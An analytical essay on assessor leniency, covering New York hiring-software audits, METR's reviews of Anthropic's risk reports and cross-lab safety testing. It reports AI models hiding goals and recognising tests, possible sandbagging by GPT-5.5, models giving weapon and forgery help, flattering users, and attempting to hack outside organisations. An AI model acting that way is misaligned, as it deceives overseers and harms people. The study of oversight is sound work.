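Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier result of nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and all their combinations contains up to 23 ratios. If low ratios occur at random at the earlier rate, an audit with 23 ratios has a 42% chance of containing at least one. Low ratios are unlikely to be completely random, so this is only a rough comparison. Even so, many employers did post results that could embarrass them.

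### Missing applicants and made-up data

Gerchick and colleagues also found that in 83% of the audits, the auditor had left applicants of unknown race or sex out of the impact ratios. Suppose software advances half of the men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. If another 50 women applied without giving their sex, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 (if the software rejected them all) or as high as 1.27 (if it advanced them all).

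Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unrealistic because it assumes that every missing applicant belonged to the group in question. When they instead assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure dropped to 28%.

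Some audits hardly tested the software. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's race or sex, so large groups will get similar results no matter how biased the software is. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

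One auditor reported the ratios and also declared whether the software had "passed". Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed any software. Failed audits may simply not have been posted, but the auditor had also passed software when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, which suggests that its standard was low as well.

It is too early to tell whether the audits are inflating. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and almost all the employers with a 2024 successor had kept the same auditor. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous one. The researchers saved permanent copies, so someone could still re-rate the early audits.

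### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have corrected some of these faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

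The 17 are only potential violations, and the Comptroller's staff may have applied the rules too strictly. But the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which makes it more likely that it missed real problems. A regulator that checks this loosely gives employers little reason to demand a careful audit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Those could help it investigate employers who post no audit for it to read. Until then it had relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants rarely know whether the law covers the software that rejected them. Those who do complain may not reach the department, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring software never did.

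## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

New York's hiring-software audits are too recent, and disappear too often, to show whether auditors are relaxing their standards. METR's reviews of Anthropic are better for tracking this. Since October 2025, METR has repeatedly assessed Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and it has published its objections along with its verdicts. METR also has a reason to be lenient, because it sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

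### A year of verdicts

Anthropic sets out its arguments in risk reports. METR judges whether a report's conclusion is right and supported by the evidence, usually after reading material that isn't public. Its first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting a hidden flaw in code. Two others covered automated research and development, in which AI systems take over research and could speed it up dangerously.

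| Review | Models | Anthropic's view of the risk | METR's verdict | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, calling it "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body | The model might pursue harmful goals without revealing them |
| March 2026, sabotage | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Weak evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities |
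| May 2026, automated R&D | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Reliance on a flawed staff survey |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Models as of 15 July 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

Between two METR reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, the detailed findings became more critical while the overall verdict stayed much the same. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) splits Anthropic's case into 16 claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind three of the claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers 15 claims about the newer Opus 4.6. METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one, and it found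 significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind seven.

Anthropic's uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise some tests as artificial. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of the company's own employees. METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

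In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's section on automated R&D didn't adequately support its conclusion. The weak point was again a staff survey, which had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

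METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) attached a more serious qualification to its verdict. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger is high. But a reader who remembers only the low risk of catastrophe will miss the finding that matters more for what Anthropic does next.

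### Has METR's standard fallen?

METR's verdicts haven't become more favourable, so they show no inflation in the usual sense of rising marks. But Anthropic's models became more capable over the year, and a more capable model can do more damage. If the models became riskier and still got the same verdict, METR's standard fell. Words like "low" are broad enough to allow this. If "low" meant any risk under 1 in 100, for example, a model's risk could grow tenfold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, without changing the verdict.

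The best evidence for a falling standard is a shift in Anthropic's argument between the first two reviews. In October 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes, and METR agreed. Such a model would struggle to carry out an elaborate plan, whatever its goals. By March 2026 Anthropic relied more on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals and that safeguards would hinder it if it did. METR thought the evidence on the model's abilities was very limited but still accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". A sceptic could say METR had asked for less proof about a stronger model.

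METR could reply that it had evidence beyond Anthropic's report. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and it could consider the uneventful weeks of public use. It also told readers that its confidence depended partly on those weeks.

Other evidence suggests that the standard did not drop. METR found fault with a larger share of Anthropic's reasoning in March than in October, and in May it judged the evidence in a whole section inadequate. In November it gave a warning that Anthropic had not given.

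Anthropic's own ratings had also changed by then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for computer security, says the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue goals nobody intended, from "very low" to "low". The post describes the R&D rating as unchanged at "low", but METR's May review lists Anthropic's earlier claim as "very low", so that rating seems to have risen too. METR could agree in both May and November without changing its standard because it was judging a different claim each time.

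The May and November reviews come closest to a repeated test because they cover the same section of successive reports. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. A model might cross one threshold but not the other.

In the two sabotage reviews, METR called an issue "significant" if the report's main conclusion still held despite it, and "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either review, but this doesn't rule out leniency, because METR has to decide whether it disagrees before it can choose the label. An assessor reluctant to contradict a company could describe every fault accurately, call them all significant, and still agree with the conclusion.

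But a strict and competent reviewer would write much the same report if Anthropic had argued badly for a conclusion that was true.

One way to tell the difference is to look for an argument that METR once rejected and later accepted. If Anthropic relied on an equally small staff survey in 2027 and METR called it sufficient, that would be good evidence of inflation. Another sign would be private opinions growing steadily harsher than the published verdicts. Blind re-rating would be harder to arrange, because any expert would recognise Opus 4 from a description of what it could do.

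Showing that the models really were low-risk would take evidence from outside the series. An assessor that doesn't need Anthropic's permission to return could examine the same material. METR could also review each model again a year later and report whether its verdict had held up. According to the same blog post, Anthropic has already revised one of its own ratings in this way, retroactively raising its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding that one of its safeguards had a gap for eleven months.

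### Why four verdicts are too few

Suppose a strict assessor would agree with claims like Anthropic's 80% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time. The strict assessor would have a 41% chance of agreeing four times in a row, and the lenient one an 81% chance. After four agreements, a reader who started out undecided should think the assessor is about twice as likely to be lenient as strict. It would take 18 agreements in a row to push those odds past 20 to 1, or four to five years of reviews at METR's recent pace. Even then, the reader would have evidence that the assessor is lenient, but not that it has become more lenient over time.

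The four verdicts also aren't independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. The same organisation wrote all four about the same company, and the March and May reviews were both mainly about Opus 4.6, so the series effectively covers only three groups of models.

The absence of a catastrophe adds little evidence of safety. If each group of models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, all three groups would avoid one 99.7% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 20, which few people would call low, they would still avoid one 86% of the time. The weeks without incident that reassured METR in March are evidence against an obvious danger, but they do little to rule out a rare one.

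### Objections that disappear before publication

METR discusses its objections with Anthropic before it publishes a review, and some of them are removed in the process. An earlier draft of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, a few of which were new.

Much of this probably reflected improvements to the risk report rather than leniency by METR. METR says the published report addressed many of the problems METR had raised. For example, at METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a description of some redacted information about how its models differed. Outsiders can judge such changes only if they see both drafts of the report and of the review, much as researchers needed supervisors' draft ratings to see what calibration committees did.

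In both March and May 2026, METR published two reviews, one of Anthropic's risk report as first sent to METR and one of a revised version, and told readers to rely on the review of the original. The updated version of METR's May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still calls the support for the report's conclusion inadequate.

Private answers are harder for readers to judge. In March, METR downgraded one significant issue to minor after Anthropic gave it unpublished information about the model's training. METR dropped a minor issue after another private explanation. It marked both changes in the review, but readers have to trust its judgment that the answers were good enough. Anthropic also admitted privately that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This slightly reassured METR about that result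 but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

Anthropic had more control over the wording of the summary of a September 2026 test of its model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of its own page, but a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a number or softened a conclusion.

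### Access, payment and redactions

The terms varied from one review to the next.

| Work | What METR could use | Payment | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, staff interviews | No cash | Small cuts to Anthropic's report, which METR thought justified |
| March 2026 review | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | No cash | Five passages of Anthropic's report, with little influence on METR's conclusions |
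| May 2026 review | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | No cash | Anthropic put no specific redactions to METR for comment |
| October 2026 review of the misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report only | No cash | None, though Anthropic could have cut or vetoed METR's text |
| November 2026 review and acceleration assessment | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | No payment, but free tokens | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

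The entries on cash for the first four reviews reflect METR's general policy, as the newsletter writer SE Gyges described it in September 2026. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts tokens, the units in which those companies sell use of their models.

In the first two reviews in the table, Anthropic had redacted parts of its own report, and METR commented on those redactions. By October 2026, Anthropic also had power over METR's text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and method but changed none of their conclusions.

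A veto lets a company keep bad reviews from the public. There is no sign that Anthropic blocked any, but the published reviews can't rule that out. An assessor who knows about a veto may also soften a report so that the company will approve it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how four companies used AI agents internally, stated that none of them had withheld anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a reassuring statement was not possible in November.

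### The evidence missing from the November assessment

METR's most ambitious work at Anthropic was an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from 12 August. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

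The public can check only part of the evidence for this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since METR had seen figures on how Anthropic trains its models, and a competitor could learn from them.

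The remaining evidence is mainly an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it are growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader who relied on the index alone would be much less sure of the conclusion than METR, which was limited in what it was allowed to explain.

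Redaction could make inflation harder to detect. A long report protects readers only if they can check its conclusion against the details. If the company removes the details and leaves the conclusion, readers have little more than a star rating and can't tell a well-supported verdict from a lenient one.

METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR's readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, unlike job seekers who find no audit on a New York employer's website.

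The redactions also don't seem to have made METR's findings more comfortable for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

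METR's access revealed one difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close it was to being false.

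Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's official review had called a crossing only plausible. A softened verdict could explain the difference, but so could timing and ordinary caution. The review was about the models of mid-July, while Cotra was writing in November with later data, and organisations often publish something more cautious than their boldest members would. Cotra also made the claim in public, which METR might have discouraged if it were worried about its access.

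### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and on 15 October the company announced that METR had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished information and report their conclusions.

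Six METR employees now have access close to that of Anthropic's own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company has no veto over what they publish, though it had one over the misalignment review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

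Anthropic intends these redactions to be narrow, but it isn't yet clear how narrow they are in practice. The November reports came out three weeks after the announcement, although METR had begun the work in August, and METR describes a right to redact any non-public information. That right is broad when most of the important evidence is non-public. Even a narrow rule could have large effects if it covered the few figures on which a conclusion depended. The next reports will be a better test, particularly if METR keeps stating what share of its key evidence it had to leave out.

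Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. The auditors in Gujarat, who also depended on their clients, became much more accurate after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

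At Anthropic, management still chooses the evaluators. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, could have asked for an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so before the August report came out, and thinks it should next time. An assessor hired by the Trust would have had less reason to worry about offending the managers whose claims it was checking.

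### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of the criticism doesn't depend on them.

METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands, so METR can't follow everything that happens there. It doesn't have to if the question is narrow, as in the November assessment, but six people can't vouch for a whole company. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have to find other work for those six, about a sixth of its staff, so it has more to lose than it did when it only read reports.

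Gyges doesn't think refusing cash makes METR financially independent. The free tokens METR gets from the companies may be worth millions of dollars and are the product those companies sell. METR uses them for research and can't easily replace them, so losing them would hurt its work even though nobody gets rich from them.

METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for the programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties may make their evaluations more lenient, since call-centre supervisors seemed to rate people they knew more generously.

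METR's published policies address some of this. METR is funded by donations, says its highest priority is accuracy and impartiality in its assessments of companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its fundraising page says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As worded, though, that rule doesn't cover money from a company's investors that reaches METR through another organisation. Disclosure also only helps readers guess which way a verdict might be biased, without removing the pressure.

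Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded staff can easily meet the equity condition, but it is harder to see how they could be operationally independent of Anthropic while working in its offices and on its equipment. Anthropic has responded to broader criticism by saying that embedded evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for safety but make it easier to verify.

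Gyges's point about power is the most relevant to inflation. Unlike bank examiners, METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them. So far this hasn't kept METR from criticising the company. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and had staff working there by August. By October six of them had wider access than before, and in November METR publicly disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted.

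That is evidence that an assessor can make some criticisms without losing its access. But in all four verdicts METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was high, or whether METR would hesitate to write that conclusion.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

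Mowshowitz found these terms weaker than the chief executive's pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could extend them later. Until it does, the agreed scopes limit what the assessors can find. If a scope leaves out an important risk, the assessors can write an accurate, favourable report that readers mistake for evidence of overall safety. The assessors can make that mistake less likely by stating what they didn't examine.

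A delay can also mislead readers. Suppose four assessors finish reports before OpenAI releases a new model, two favourable and two unfavourable, and OpenAI asks for the unfavourable ones to be held back for two months. Customers choosing a model at launch would see only the favourable reports. All four would eventually be public, so a researcher who counted them a year later would find no bias, but people would already have made many of the decisions that depended on them. Publishing the date each assessor finished would let readers see whether unfavourable reports take longer to appear.

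Four assessors allow comparisons that METR's reviews of Anthropic can't, as long as at least two of them judge the same claim. If their scopes don't overlap, a strict report from Apollo and a mild one from Goodfire may describe different risks. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to let evaluators publish such disagreements. METR, which now works inside both companies, could also assess the same question at each of them at the same time. A difference between its two findings would be easier to interpret than another "low" for Anthropic alone, but the comparison wouldn't reveal whether METR was equally lenient towards both.

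## Safety tests by rival labs and contracted red-teamers

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. In such an exchange, each company can answer a harsh report with one of its own. Anthropic can't rate METR in return for criticism, though it can end METR's access. AI companies also compete for customers, so each may gain from finding fault with the other.

### What the two companies found

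OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests.

| Test | Claude models | OpenAI's models |
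|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Best of all | o3 slightly behind, others further behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden content | Scored below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors on the main test | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly the weakest |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | Refused as many as 70% of questions | o3 and o4-mini refused less but gave more false answers |
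| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the user | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weaker | o3 among the best, o4-mini weaker |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises both labs' results. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, though they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

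OpenAI could have made Claude look worse by reporting its automated test results without checking them. In its main jailbreak test, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations, and software graded the answers. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's lower score. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away elderly and disabled tenants. Opus 4 declined and explained how to choose tenants lawfully, but the software marked this as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal.

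OpenAI also published embarrassing answers from its own models. When testers rephrased a request for help deceiving a health inspector as a question about how restaurants had done so in the past, o4-mini explained how to forge the paperwork. The other reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted the same rewording.

Some of Claude's good results may reflect the choice of test. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that its red-teamers had developed to defeat its own models. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude might have other weaknesses that those prompts don't expose. A company that tests a rival with its existing tools can therefore be unintentionally lenient.

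The two companies published at the same time, on 27 August 2025, but OpenAI must have seen Anthropic's findings beforehand, because its own post discussed them. OpenAI's description of the exercise doesn't make clear whether Anthropic had also seen OpenAI's text or whether either company could ask for changes. Employers and freelancers on the labour platform, by contrast, had to rate each other without seeing each other's ratings.

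### Would rivals trade leniency?

Suppose two companies test each other and each finds a serious fault. A company that publishes the fault it found gains 2 points, because it looks rigorous and its rival looks worse. The rival loses 5 points because people trust it less. In a single round, each company does better by publishing, whatever the other does. If both publish, each ends up with −3 points instead of the 0 it would have if neither published.

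A second round gives them a way to cooperate. Suppose company B copies in round two whatever company A did in round one. The table shows only the parts of A's score that depend on its first choice.

| A's choice in round one | Effect in round one | Effect in round two, if it happens | Total if round two is certain | Average total if round two has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the fault | +2 | −5 | −3 | +0.5 |
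| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A should keep quiet if the chance of a second round is above 40%, because 40% of 5 is 2. But if both companies know that the second round is the last, B will gain 2 points by publishing then, even if A kept quiet in the first. A therefore has no selfish reason to keep quiet in the first round unless B feels obliged to return favours or both expect the tests to continue.

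This suggests that rival labs' reports on each other could become milder as testing becomes routine, even if the models don't improve. Companies that doubt they will test each other again have little reason to hold back criticism. Once they expect to do it every year, each has more to lose from offending the other.

Rivalry can also make reports too harsh. If a company earns the same 2 points for reporting an exaggerated fault as for a real one, it may exaggerate. Fear of similar treatment in the next round would discourage exaggeration as well as reports of real faults, so reciprocity can make a report fairer or too lenient, depending on what the tester would otherwise have written.

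The 2025 reports seem to reflect a wish to look rigorous more than an agreement to go easy on each other, though two companies that simply wanted to be accurate might have written much the same. The reports included a refusal rate of up to 70%, which is awkward for a company that sells a useful assistant, and instructions for biological weapons, which are worse. But they don't look like attacks, since OpenAI corrected for grading errors that favoured its own models and warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and didn't directly represent how models misbehave in ordinary use.

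Each company also risked little by reporting the other's faults candidly in 2025. All the models were already public, so outsiders could have found many of the same faults and exposed a tester who had kept quiet. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and could answer criticism of its older models by pointing to improvements in the new one. If the rival in the example loses only 1 point from a published fault, the tester does better by publishing even when a second round is certain. The exchange therefore gives little idea of what either company would do if it found a serious fault in a model that its rival was about to launch.

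### Attempts to continue

*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special API access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the revocation was unrelated to the tests. Even so, a rival that needs access for its tests can lose it for reasons unrelated to what it writes.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba wanted such testing to spread and considered this kind of collaboration increasingly important as AI became more consequential. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the two companies later came close to a new agreement, even before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. However, the 2025 exchange appears to be the only one with published results from both sides.

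Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch the new body by early 2027, without government oversight.

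A shared body could make it harder for two companies to trade favours, because its own staff could do the testing. But if the companies control the body's standards, they don't need to trade favours. They would all benefit from a standard that their models can easily pass, and no outside rival would have a say. Much will depend on who appoints the testers and who can change the standard.

### What a red-teaming contract allows

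Most outside testers aren't competitors of the company they test, but many work under contracts that restrict what they can publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. But the developer still decides which version of the model to provide, when to provide it and which safeguards to remove.

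The developer may influence the test itself too. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks those who measure its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, and gives them guidance on drawing out a model's best performance. This can make a test stricter, because a model may seem unable to do something dangerous that it could do with better tools. The UK's AISI, for example, raised performance in a hacking test by up to 59% by letting models use ten times as many tokens. But assessors who rely on such guidance depend on the company to know what its model can do and to tell them.

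A vague agreement about scope can be dangerous. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while Irregular, a security firm, was testing OpenAI models. The models had internet access to make the tests realistic, but OpenAI and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In separate British tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack outside organisations. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the Irregular tests used reduced safeguards and didn't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI had given a similar warning about its own tests of a rival's model, Claude.

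The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 gave it much more control over what testers published than over how they tested. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements. One clause required them to submit research to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. Another treated both their work and the contract's terms as confidential.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy, but the approval clause, as published, didn't limit its grounds for refusing. The company listed reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had published after such a review, though the list can't show how many others, if any, it rejected.

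Testers can get around some of these limits by testing again after launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish freely if they ran their tests independently on the released model. A red-teamer who found a fault before launch can therefore publish it if they find it again in the released model. But if OpenAI has fixed the fault, the red-teamer may be unable to show how unsafe the earlier version was, and some faults are visible only with the special access that testers get before launch.

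OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but OpenAI still decides who gets the next contract, as the factories did in Gujarat.

The same survey shows why written terms can be poor evidence of independence. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked options that would let evaluators publish without approval and have their reports reproduced in full. It also reported giving testers more than three weeks of access, compared with more than two at OpenAI. These terms were better on paper, but Zhipu named no evaluator and wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with some, so outsiders couldn't check whether anyone had tested under those terms. xAI said it had commissioned no such tests before release.

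Someone other than the company can judge red-teamers' findings. *FLARE-AI* describes a 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants received a detailed statement of what a model was meant to do and filed evidence of its flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes. This works better for a released model that many people can test than for a secret one that only a few contractors may see.

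### From the assessor's finding to the system card

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that it published excerpts from assessors' reports in its system cards and had "the final say" on their content. Sometimes it instead wrote its own summary and showed it to the assessor before release. The assessor could then point out a mistake or ask for a missing caveat, but couldn't insist on a change. METR had a somewhat stronger position with Claude Mythos 5.1 because it approved the final text.

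System cards often contain little detail. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. They also cite analyses that found the quality of public reporting had declined over time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers disclose more about their chemical and biological tests in areas where the reports still reveal little. Less detailed reports make inflation harder to detect and a favourable summary less informative, though they aren't necessarily inflated, since a company can leave out good results as well as bad.

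The 2025 exchange allows a rough comparison between an assessor's findings and a developer's summary of them, because OpenAI summarised what Anthropic had found.

| Subject | Anthropic's findings, according to Techzine | OpenAI's summary of them |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | The most robust model | Reasoning models such as o3 "showed robustness", confirming OpenAI's own results |
| Help with misuse | Some models gave detailed instructions for drugs, biological weapons and terrorist scenarios | Results fit OpenAI's existing efforts to reduce content "such as hate speech or illicit advice" |

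OpenAI's summary kept the praise for o3 but left out the findings about weapons and terrorism. It acknowledged that Anthropic had found areas with room for improvement, but someone who read only this summary would probably not guess that a model had explained how to make a biological weapon. Techzine may have picked out the most alarming findings for a short article, so the table could exaggerate the difference. OpenAI also linked to Anthropic's full report and recommended reading both, which readers can't do when the assessor's report is confidential.

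In this case, the assessor itself judged o3 favorably, while the developer's editing produced the mild description of misuse. A lenient assessor and heavy editing by the developer can lead to the same sentence in a system card, but they need different remedies, because stricter assessors won't help readers if the developer then removes the criticism.

Developers sometimes report bad findings without softening them. OpenAI's 2026 playbook describes several, including AISI's discovery of a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single attack method that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook adds that tests can also exaggerate a danger if they give the attacker an unrealistically large budget. That point is fair, but OpenAI has an interest in making it because AISI had just defeated its safeguards.

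Another example in the playbook shows how easily an accurate summary could mislead. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was taking a safety test in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases. This is the main reason to doubt that the model wouldn't deliberately underperform. OpenAI reported both findings, but a system card could have mentioned only the first.

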